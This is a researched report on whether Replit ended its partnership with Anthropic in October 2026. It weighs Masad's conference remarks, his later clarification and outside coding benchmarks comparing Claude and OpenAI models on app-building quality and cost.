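Replit was still adopting new Claude models. In its September 25 release note, it added Claude Opus 5.5 alongside GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna Fast, and in its October 2 note, it added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Power and GPT-6.1 Sol to Max. Replit was updating Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at about the same pace. By then, Claude was mainly an option for paid work, where customers or the router could choose it over strong alternatives.

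Stating Replit's reliance on Anthropic as a percentage would require usage figures, and the result would depend on whether they counted builds or spending. Suppose that out of every 100 builds, OpenAI's Luna handled 80 and Claude Opus 5 handled 20. At the costs in the salon example, Replit would pay about $42 for Luna and $259 for Claude. Anthropic would receive 86% of the money, although Masad could still describe the company as running mostly on OpenAI.

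Even a complete count for September would not show how much work had moved from Claude to OpenAI. Free Mode encouraged people to ask for things they would not have paid for, so some of Luna's work was new. To separate the new work from work that had moved, Replit would have to compare each provider's use before and after August 19, ideally for the same customers. It would also have to count how often the router sent work to Claude in the paid modes, and how often customers overrode the router.

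## What did Amjad Masad say in October 2026, and did the partnership end?

On October 15, 2026, Masad told an audience at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco, that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic. He cited cost, the quality of the partnership and model performance. Replit customers could still use Claude afterward, as Masad soon acknowledged. It is less clear whether a business arrangement between the companies ended, such as a discount or early access to new models.

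### The remark and its date

The conference ran from October 13 to 15, according to Moscone Center's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026*, so Masad cannot have spoken there on October 16. EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* dates his talk at a San Francisco conference to Thursday, October 15. البديل's Arabic report, *مسعد ينهي شراكة Replit مع Anthropic ويتجه لـ OpenAI* (2026), also gives the day as Thursday. It came out on the afternoon of October 16, San Francisco time, and coverage like this may explain the October 16 date. Rockweew's Brazilian report, *Replit adota OpenAI como padrão e abandona Anthropic* (2026), gives the date as "Thursday (17)", but October 17 was a Saturday.

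EconoTimes covers only Masad's description that day of Replit as a "self-driving company", in which agents gather the code and ticket details for a support request and employees decide what to tell the customer. It does not mention Anthropic. According to Rockweew, Masad was speaking on a panel, where people rarely define their terms, and "working with" a model provider can mean anything from buying tokens to planning launches together.

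### How much did he explain?

Masad said the most about performance. Rockweew quotes him in Portuguese as saying, roughly, "I think ChatGPT is better now." He was presumably using the name of OpenAI's chat product to mean its models in general. He cited public and private benchmarks in which OpenAI's Sol and Astra models did better than their competitors at creating applications from scratch. OpenAI had released three Sol models by then, and Rockweew does not specify which one he meant.

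*Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026), a German report, gives a broader version of the claim, that OpenAI's models consistently produced better results in vibe coding. The difference matters because much of that work is revision. The salon owner builds a booking site once but may ask for changes for years. Even if OpenAI's models were better at the first build, Claude could still be better for the changes.

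Masad's preference for OpenAI in October may not have lasted long, given how often his ranking changed. In April he had ranked Anthropic's models best for the agent's main loop, and in August he had preferred Moonshot AI's Kimi to Claude for design.

Neither Rockweew nor البديل reports Masad giving a price, a saving or a contract term. He had been more specific in August, when he thanked OpenAI for the price cuts that let Replit offer Free Mode to millions of people. Public prices also support his remarks on cost, since by October GPT-6.1 Sol cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. Rockweew warns that Replit's customers may not see any of the saving. Free Mode users would not see it directly, because Replit pays for their tokens, but a cheaper model might let Replit raise their usage limits.

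The quality of the partnership is the least explained of the reasons, because neither report includes a specific complaint about Anthropic. Masad could have been unhappy about discounts, computing capacity, early access or Anthropic's competing products, all of which had caused friction between Anthropic and other customers. OpenAI's August announcement does show what OpenAI was offering. It emphasizes "reliable inference at scale", meaning enough computing power to answer requests from a very large number of users, and it came with a joint launch.

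The reasons also overlap. If OpenAI gave Replit a discount, Masad could have counted it either as lower cost or as a sign of a better partner.

Rockweew reports that Masad also said Replit had until recently been one of Anthropic's five largest customers, and concludes that the switch was a significant blow to Anthropic. The five largest customers together brought in about 25% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, and Replit's share was at most about 2.3% if it paid for Claude out of its own revenue. The other four would therefore have had to average at least 5.7% each. That is possible, but it means that losing a top-five customer could have little effect on Anthropic's total revenue.

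### The denial and the clarification

البديل reports that an informed source, who asked not to be named, denied that the partnership had ended and said it was continuing. Its summary says the partnership is continuing "partially". Rockweew and *Streit um Partnerschaft* mention several insiders instead of one. Rockweew credits TechCrunch, and the other two reports give much the same account, so all three probably go back to the same denial.

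None of these reports identifies the source's employer. Someone at Anthropic would have had reason to play down the loss of a well-known customer, since the company was less than two weeks from filing its stock-market prospectus. Someone at Replit might have wanted to reassure customers who used Claude. Neither motive makes the denial false. The source may also have meant something narrower than Masad did, since a supply contract can stay in force after the buyer has moved most of its work elsewhere.

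According to Rockweew, Masad narrowed his statement after the panel, saying that Replit remained neutral about models and that users could still choose Claude or other supported models. He described OpenAI as "now our preferred partner" for powering Replit Agent, citing performance, economics and the strength of the partnership. Rockweew published its article on October 18, so Masad clarified his statement within three days of the talk.

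Rockweew published these words in Portuguese, and the English here is translated back from that, so Masad's exact phrasing is uncertain. Rockweew also got the date of the talk wrong, so some caution about the details is warranted. But the substance of the clarification agrees with Replit's documentation. In it, Masad also repeats the three reasons he gave on stage, but now for preferring OpenAI rather than for leaving Anthropic.

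According to Rockweew's summary, the partnership with Anthropic "officially" ended, but nothing in the quoted clarification supports the word "officially". Neither Rockweew nor البديل quotes Anthropic, OpenAI or Google on the dispute. OpenAI announced its partnership with Replit two months before the talk.

### Claude on Replit after the talk

Replit had added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to its menu 13 days before Masad spoke, so if it did stop using Claude, it must have done so suddenly.

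Evidence from after the talk suggests that the partnership did not end. But the picture of Claude Fable 5 in Replit's late-November documentation is weak evidence, even if it was current, because Replit had said in July that the available models varied by organization and by each user's authorization.

The rule that enterprise administrators must keep at least one Anthropic model enabled is harder to dismiss. It was still in Replit's documentation in early December and would make no sense if Replit had dropped Claude. According to البديل, enterprise customers accounted for 15% of Replit's revenue in 2026, up from 2% the year before, and business customers of all kinds brought in more than half. Withdrawing Claude would have forced Replit to change the lists of approved models that many enterprise customers had already set up.

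On December 2, almost seven weeks after the talk, Replit reported a fault in its Anthropic models. The problem began at 03:54 UTC, according to outages.live, a website that copies companies' official status notices. At 04:21, Replit wrote, "We have identified the root cause and are pushing a fix." Replit's customers were therefore still using Claude through Replit, and its engineers were maintaining the connection. The wording also suggests that the fault was in Replit's own software, since Replit could not have repaired a failure inside Anthropic.

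However, the notice did not specify which product had the fault. Replit has a separate product from the agent, Replit AI Integrations, which sells access to Claude and to models from OpenAI, Google and OpenRouter for use in customers' finished applications. If the December fault affected only these applications, the notice would not be evidence that the agent still used Claude. The clarification and the documentation are better evidence on that point, because both concern the models customers could choose on Replit.

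Anthropic's customer story about Replit was also still online in early December. It describes Replit as having stayed with Claude across several generations of models, but the newest model it names is Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had published the story by June and had apparently not updated it to include the models Replit used later.

Companies often leave old marketing pages up, so this one is weak evidence that the partnership continued. If there were a 70% chance that Anthropic would leave the story online for seven weeks after a break, and a 95% chance without one, finding it still online would raise the probability of a continuing partnership from 50% to only about 58%. A deleted page would have been more informative, because at those rates deletion is six times as likely after a break.

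### Three ways to understand the break

Masad's statement could mean that Replit stopped using Claude, that it kept its arrangement with Anthropic but sent work to OpenAI's models first, or that a commercial arrangement had ended and Replit went on buying Claude as an ordinary customer.

| Evidence | Full break | Loss of default status | End of a commercial arrangement, access kept |
|---|---|---|---|
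| Masad's remark on stage | Fits | Fits only if he was speaking loosely | Fits |
| The unnamed source's denial | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts, unless the source meant only that Replit still bought Claude |
| Masad's clarification | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Replit's documentation in November and December | Conflicts, unless it was out of date | Fits | Fits |
| The status notice of December 2 | Conflicts, unless Claude remained only in customers' finished applications | Fits | Fits |
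| Anthropic's customer story | Slightly against | Fits | Slightly against |

A full break is very unlikely, because it would require Masad's clarification to be wrong or badly reported and Replit's documentation to be out of date in two places. A slower exit is harder to rule out. Replit could have decided by October to drop Claude but kept it running while customers moved to other models, in which case its engineers would still have had to fix a fault in December. But Masad's clarification gave no end date, and he presented the choice of models as part of how Replit worked.

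The interpretation that Claude lost its default status fits the most evidence, but the timing is a problem. Rockweew reports the change of default as news from the conference and says Claude had remained the basis of the platform until then. However, since August, Core and Pro customers had been starting on OpenAI's Luna, and enterprise customers had been starting on automatic routing. If Masad meant only the default, he was announcing a change that had largely happened two months earlier.

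Masad may have been referring to a newer change in the paid modes. If Replit had adjusted its router to favor Sol and Astra for difficult builds, Anthropic would have lost the work that was still most valuable to it. Masad called OpenAI the preferred partner for powering the agent, which would fit such a change but would fit the August launch equally well.

Rockweew infers that losing the default drastically reduced the number of requests Anthropic received from Replit and the revenue from them. A large drop in requests is likely if most people accept the default. The effect on revenue depends on which requests moved, since a small share of the builds could still bring in most of the money.

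The third possibility, that a commercial arrangement ended, best explains why Masad mentioned the quality of the partnership. Cost and performance are enough to explain a new default, but a complaint about the partnership suggests that something between the companies had also changed, such as a discount, a preview program or the amount of help Replit received from Anthropic's engineers. Replit could have lost any of these and still bought Claude through Google Cloud, or perhaps through OpenRouter, which Replit already offered to customers for their own applications.

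The unnamed source's denial is the main evidence against this explanation. If the source knew the contract terms and meant that they had not changed, no arrangement had ended. If the source meant only that Replit was still a paying customer, the denial does not contradict Masad. The published reports quote too little of the source to show which meaning was intended.

A change in the commercial terms could also cause a change in the default. Suppose Replit had been spending $10 million a month on Claude with a 20% discount. Without the discount, the same use would cost $12.5 million, and a router that takes cost into account would send more work to OpenAI even if neither company's models had changed. The reverse is also possible, because a customer that moves its routine work elsewhere may lose its volume discount.

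Replit's continued access to Claude therefore does not show whether the companies were still partners. Better evidence would be the price Replit paid after October, or whether it still received previews of unreleased Claude models. If Replit offered a new Claude model on its release day, that would be weaker evidence, because Replit might be able to get the model from Google that day without Anthropic's help.

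## Were OpenAI's models better at building apps?

In outside tests from autumn 2026, OpenAI's models were not consistently better at building applications. In the closest comparison, the best Claude model available when Masad spoke scored about three points above the best OpenAI model, but the gap could be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower than both but cost about a third as much per application as that Claude model. Replit's own benchmark, ViBench, has stricter grading, and Masad may have seen a clearer OpenAI lead there.

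### The first ViBench

Replit developed ViBench with Georgian, an investment firm that owns part of Replit. Most earlier coding benchmarks, like SWE-bench, did not require models to build a whole application. Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues drew the tasks in *ViBench* (2026) from records of what Replit's users had built. Vaezipoor explains in *Vibe Check* that the team turned anonymized versions of those applications into plain-English requirements and left every technical decision to the model. The tasks included building a booking system for a barber shop, a clone of the chat program Slack and the party game Mafia.

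To grade an application, an agent opens it in a browser and follows a test plan that people wrote. For Mafia, it plays a round and checks whether the app follows the rules. The grade does not depend on which database or programming language the model chose.

The benchmark's main score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model completes on its first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 41.9%, the two best results among nine models. Each score is based on 105 applications or extensions, of which Claude completed 48 and GPT-5.2 completed 44. With so few tasks, chance could move either score up or down by almost ten points.

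Some tasks were to build a new application, and others were to add a feature to an existing one. Adding a feature to a clean reference version was easier than starting from nothing. But seven of the nine models did worse when they had to extend their own code, because it contained their earlier mistakes. The salon owner is usually in this situation, asking the agent to change a site it built.

Scores had risen quickly by May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the tasks on the public leaderboard for building from scratch and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. The leaderboard covered 24 applications, so the difference amounts to about a third of one application. Both sets of results put Claude slightly ahead, but they predate Sol and Astra, so they don't show whether Masad was right about those models.

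A test is also of little use for choosing between the leading models if they score almost 90% on it. The ViBench team added harder tasks during the summer. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), which used ViBench applications to compare ways of finding bugs, lists ten of them under the name ViBench 1.5.

### How ViBench 2.0 works

Replit released a new version of its benchmark on November 3, 2026, 19 days after Masad's talk. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) says Replit uses the benchmark to select the models for its platform, so Masad had probably seen some of its results by October. Those results may be the private benchmarks he mentioned.

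ViBench 2.0 has 17 web products based on widely used software. The model builds each one through a series of feature requests, 241 in all, or about 14 per product. Only the finished product is graded. A browser agent runs its test plans, which average 32 per product and total 544, and the build must pass every plan to count as a pass.

The salon's first request might be for a booking page, its fifth for reminder emails and its ninth for a second location. If the ninth change makes the calendar show the wrong day, the build fails, even though the calendar worked after the first request.

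*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark with a similar design, illustrates such requests. In one, the owner of a page of links wants to pin the best ones to the top. A link unpinned later should return to its old position instead of the bottom of the list. EvoWeb checks this request with five browser tests. Three test the new feature, one checks that a change also appears in the page's preview, and one checks that a link scheduled in an earlier request is still visible at the right times. A model that focuses on pinning could easily fail the last test.

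### How can 98% of tests give 65% of products?

The three strongest models in ViBench 2.0 passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Even a small failure rate per plan makes it much less likely that a product passes every plan. If a product has 32 plans and a model has an independent 98% chance of passing each one, it has a 52% chance of passing them all (0.98³²).

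The real result was somewhat better than that, probably because failures cluster. One broken login page can make several plans fail in the same product without affecting others. In 100 builds with 32 plans each, a 98% pass rate means 64 failed plans. If those failures fell in 35 builds, an average of 1.8 each, the other 65 would work completely. The highest plan score and the highest build score may also belong to different models.

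Small differences in reliability compound under this rule, as they do over the steps of a long build. With 32 independent plans, a model that passes 97% of them delivers a working product 38% of the time, compared with 52% for a model that passes 98%. Masad could therefore have seen a large lead for OpenAI in a test like this while a benchmark that counts individual features showed almost none.

The same effect helps explain the fastest improvement that Catasta reports. Across three releases of one model family, pass@1 on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. If plans pass or fail independently, that rise requires the share of passed plans to grow only from about 90% to 98%. But if a failed build has to start again from the beginning, the average number of attempts per working product fell from about 33 to about two. Since each attempt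 also cost less than half as much, a working product became at least 35 times cheaper.

Real users seldom start again when they find a fault. The salon owner would ask the agent to fix it, so a product that fails one plan out of 32 may be a few minutes from working. The strict score is more informative about faults the owner would not notice, such as a calendar that sometimes accepts two appointments for the same time.

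*Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) found a similar lack of reliability in larger engineering jobs. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of five to 15 steps, and each step builds on the code the agent wrote in earlier steps. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model.

### Which models did Replit test?

Catasta's abstract does not name the nine models or the family that improved, and it gives no cost in dollars, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Masad's ranking.

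The improving family could plausibly be OpenAI's Sol line, which had three releases by October (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol). In the salon example, the build costs 55% less with GPT-6.1 Sol than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus line also had three recent releases (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5), but the salon build costs only 29% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. To halve the cost of a build, the Opus models would also have needed to use fewer tokens. The family could also be another company's, as long as its models are closed, because no open-weight model delivered a working product.

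The Claude models in the test were almost certainly available to Masad before his talk. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of models that took a well-known reasoning benchmark, has Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, with no Claude model in between. Fable 5.2 came out six days after ViBench 2.0, so Replit could have included it only with a preview from Anthropic. Replit would likewise have needed a preview from OpenAI to include the GPT-6.2 models, which the list dates to November 17.

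The number of builds limits how precisely the test can rank models. The figures of 3% and 53% match one and 17 successes in 32 attempts, which would mean that Replit had each model build each public product four times. If so, the margin of error on the 53% is about 17 points either way. Four builds of each of the 17 products would give 68 attempts and a margin of about 11 points around 65%. The true uncertainty would be larger, because builds of the same product tend to succeed or fail together. The order of the three strongest models could easily be partly due to luck.

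### Can a customer of the model providers grade them fairly?

Replit wrote and ran the test, and it buys the models that the test ranks. Its joint launch with OpenAI in August also gives it a reason to publicize results that favor OpenAI. But Replit has a stronger reason to want accurate results for its own use, because it would lose customers if it chose a bad model. According to Vaezipoor, Replit ran the first ViBench about ten times a week to check its agent's performance and cost. *Partial Routing* (2026) adds that Replit combined these runs with A/B tests, which give different versions of the agent to different users and compare the results.

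The benchmark's history does not suggest that Replit designed it to make OpenAI look good. Claude led the first published results. Catasta presented ViBench with Anthropic employee Hannah Moran at an Anthropic event on May 6, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026).

The benchmark's harness could also introduce a less deliberate bias. If it reuses prompts or tools that Replit tuned for one provider's models, those models will have an advantage that they would lose elsewhere.

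*Partial Routing* shows how large such effects can be on the 15 applications of the first ViBench. In one run, an agent that did all the work itself scored 74.3 and cost $1.07. An agent that handed some of the work to another model scored 88.1 and cost $0.60 with carefully tuned instructions, but scored 73.3 with no guidance on when to hand work over. The instructions therefore changed the score by almost 15 points, several times Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 in the original paper.

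Replit has published eight of the products with the harness and the grader, so another group can repeat that part of the test with a different harness. It kept the other nine private, so model providers cannot train on them, but outsiders also cannot check Replit's results on them. Training to the test is a realistic concern, since Vaezipoor hoped that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would use ViBench to improve their models.

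The grader can also make mistakes. Zhong and colleagues compared the first version with human experts on 1,082 test steps, and the two agreed on 99% of them. That is good enough when each step counts a little toward a score, but it would mean far too many errors under ViBench 2.0's rule. If each of a product's 32 plans had ten steps and the grader wrongly failed one step in a hundred, a perfect product would pass all 320 steps only 4% of the time.

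Some models delivered a working product in up to 65% of builds, so the new grader must wrongly fail products much less often than that. Catasta says Replit validated its grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable, though the abstract gives no error rate. The grader could also pass broken features, which would make the models look better than they are and would not show up in this calculation.

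Even a perfect grader can find only the faults that its test plans cover. *Spec-Driven PBT* ran two other kinds of automated test on 25 ViBench applications that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 had built. One kind was derived from the requirements and the other from the code. The requirements-based tests found more candidate bugs than the code-based tests in 14 applications, fewer in six and the same number in five.

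### The closest outside test

The testing company Vals AI has no stake in Replit's choice of model. Its *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) gives each model up to five hours to build a web application from a description that is less than a page long and free of technical terms. One of the applications, Zeeter, is a small social network with followers, likes and a search page. The models can use a database, a payment service in test mode and a browser, and they all work in the same harness, a modified version of the open-source OpenHands.

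A browser agent then tests the result. Each application has 20 to 60 tests, and a test passes only if every step succeeds. The score is the average share of tests passed, so a model can score well without ever producing a completely working application. The table gives the results for the main Claude and OpenAI models as of December 3, 2026.

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Tokens per application | Available when Masad spoke? |
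|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 34.7 million | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 | 117.0 million | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 13.9 million | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.7% | $33.37 | 57.4 million | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% | $7.92 | 7.1 million | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.5% | $35.77 | 112.3 million | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5% | $38.51 | 16.4 million | Yes |
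| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.6% | $6.07 | 92.5 million | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.1% | $6.23 | 21.7 million | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.6% | $26.36 | 64.0 million | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | $33.88 | 50.7 million | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.3% | $1.35 | 63.9 million | Yes |

Among the models available in mid-October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.4 points, and two other Claude models were slightly ahead of Astra. These gaps are small. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026) reported margins of error of more than four points for each leading score in an earlier round of results, published in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was first in that round with 61.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 57.6%. Opus 4.6 had narrowly beaten a slightly older OpenAI model on ViBench, so the order depended on the test and the exact release.

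Masad would not have seen the scores in this table. Until November 23, Vals AI counted a test as passed if 90% of its steps succeeded. It then raised the requirement to 100% and added a second AI judge that reviews every failed check against screenshots and other evidence, so that the browser agent's mistakes don't count against the application. Vals AI regraded the models' existing applications under the new rules. All the scores fell, and the ranking of some models may have changed.

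The costs support Masad better than the scores do. GPT-6.1 Sol built an application for $6.23, compared with $19.73 for Sonnet 5.5 and $35.77 for Opus 5.5. Its listed price per token is half that of Opus 5.5, but it cost less than a fifth as much per application because it also used about a fifth as many tokens.

They would have been just as misleading about Astra. Its list price per token was two and a half times that of Opus 5.5, but it needed about a seventh as many tokens, and the two models cost nearly the same per application. Opus 5.5's tokens cost an average of about $0.32 per million, close to its price for cached text, while Astra's cost about $2.34. Astra was probably getting much less of its input from the cache, which could be due to a fault in OpenHands that Replit's harness does not have.

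Anthropic also had a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Sol at almost the same cost. It came out only eight days before Masad's talk, so Replit had little time to adapt its agent to it. By late November, OpenAI had a much clearer cost advantage with GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored higher than Haiku 5.5 at about half the price.

A model that scores within a few points of the leader at a third of the cost could well be the better choice for Replit, and Masad may have meant this when he said OpenAI's models were better. But Vals AI's results do not support the separate claim that they did better at building applications from scratch. Replit could still have gotten a different ranking with its own harness or its stricter grading.

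### Changing applications and writing tests

Most other comparisons from that autumn give the models existing code to change, which is closer to the salon owner's later requests than to the first one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October 27, grades whether a change is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition singled out GPT-6.1 Sol for its performance relative to its cost, which also stood out in Vals AI's test.

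Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on companies' private code, which they cannot have seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first, with 38.8%, and Astra second, but the test has only ten tasks. The makers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) had found a wider gap in August on smaller jobs in an existing application, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded 92% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 84%. However, professional programmers wrote the code in most of these projects, while Replit's agent mostly works on code that an AI wrote.

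Snorkel AI tests that situation more directly by having an agent extend its own code through a series of checkpoints. By its strictest measure, Astra solved 32 of 196 checkpoints at its highest effort setting, at a cost of $3.87 per checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 28, but Opus ran at medium effort and cost $0.99 per checkpoint. At medium effort, Astra solved 29 and cost $1.33 per checkpoint. OpenAI's models were at most slightly better on this test, and Claude was cheaper. However, the share of duplicated passages in Claude's code was more than four times that in Astra's, which could make later changes harder.

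For its comparison, Snorkel AI ran OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, each company's own harness, so the results show what a programmer would get from each company's product. On Replit, every model runs in Replit's own harness, where the differences could be smaller or larger.

Replit's agent also has to write tests to check the applications it builds. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked models to write test suites from a description of what the software should do. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 55.5 for $10.56. Astra scored 50.1 for $2.18, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.7 for $0.89. A router that chose models only by how well they build applications would miss this difference. Replit could reasonably have had Sol write the salon's booking page and a stronger model write the test that checks whether two customers can book the same stylist.

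Comparisons by individual developers add some evidence on cost. In *Vibecode Benchmarks*, Rašić has models build the same small games from a single request and publishes the games for anyone to play, without scoring them. A strategy game, a Minecraft-like game and a flight simulator cost $64 in total to build with Claude Opus 5 in July and $39 with Opus 5.5 in September. Rašić ran both models in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, where Anthropic's price cut clearly saved money. It saved none in Vals AI's test, which used OpenHands and found that Opus 5.5 cost slightly more per application than Opus 5.
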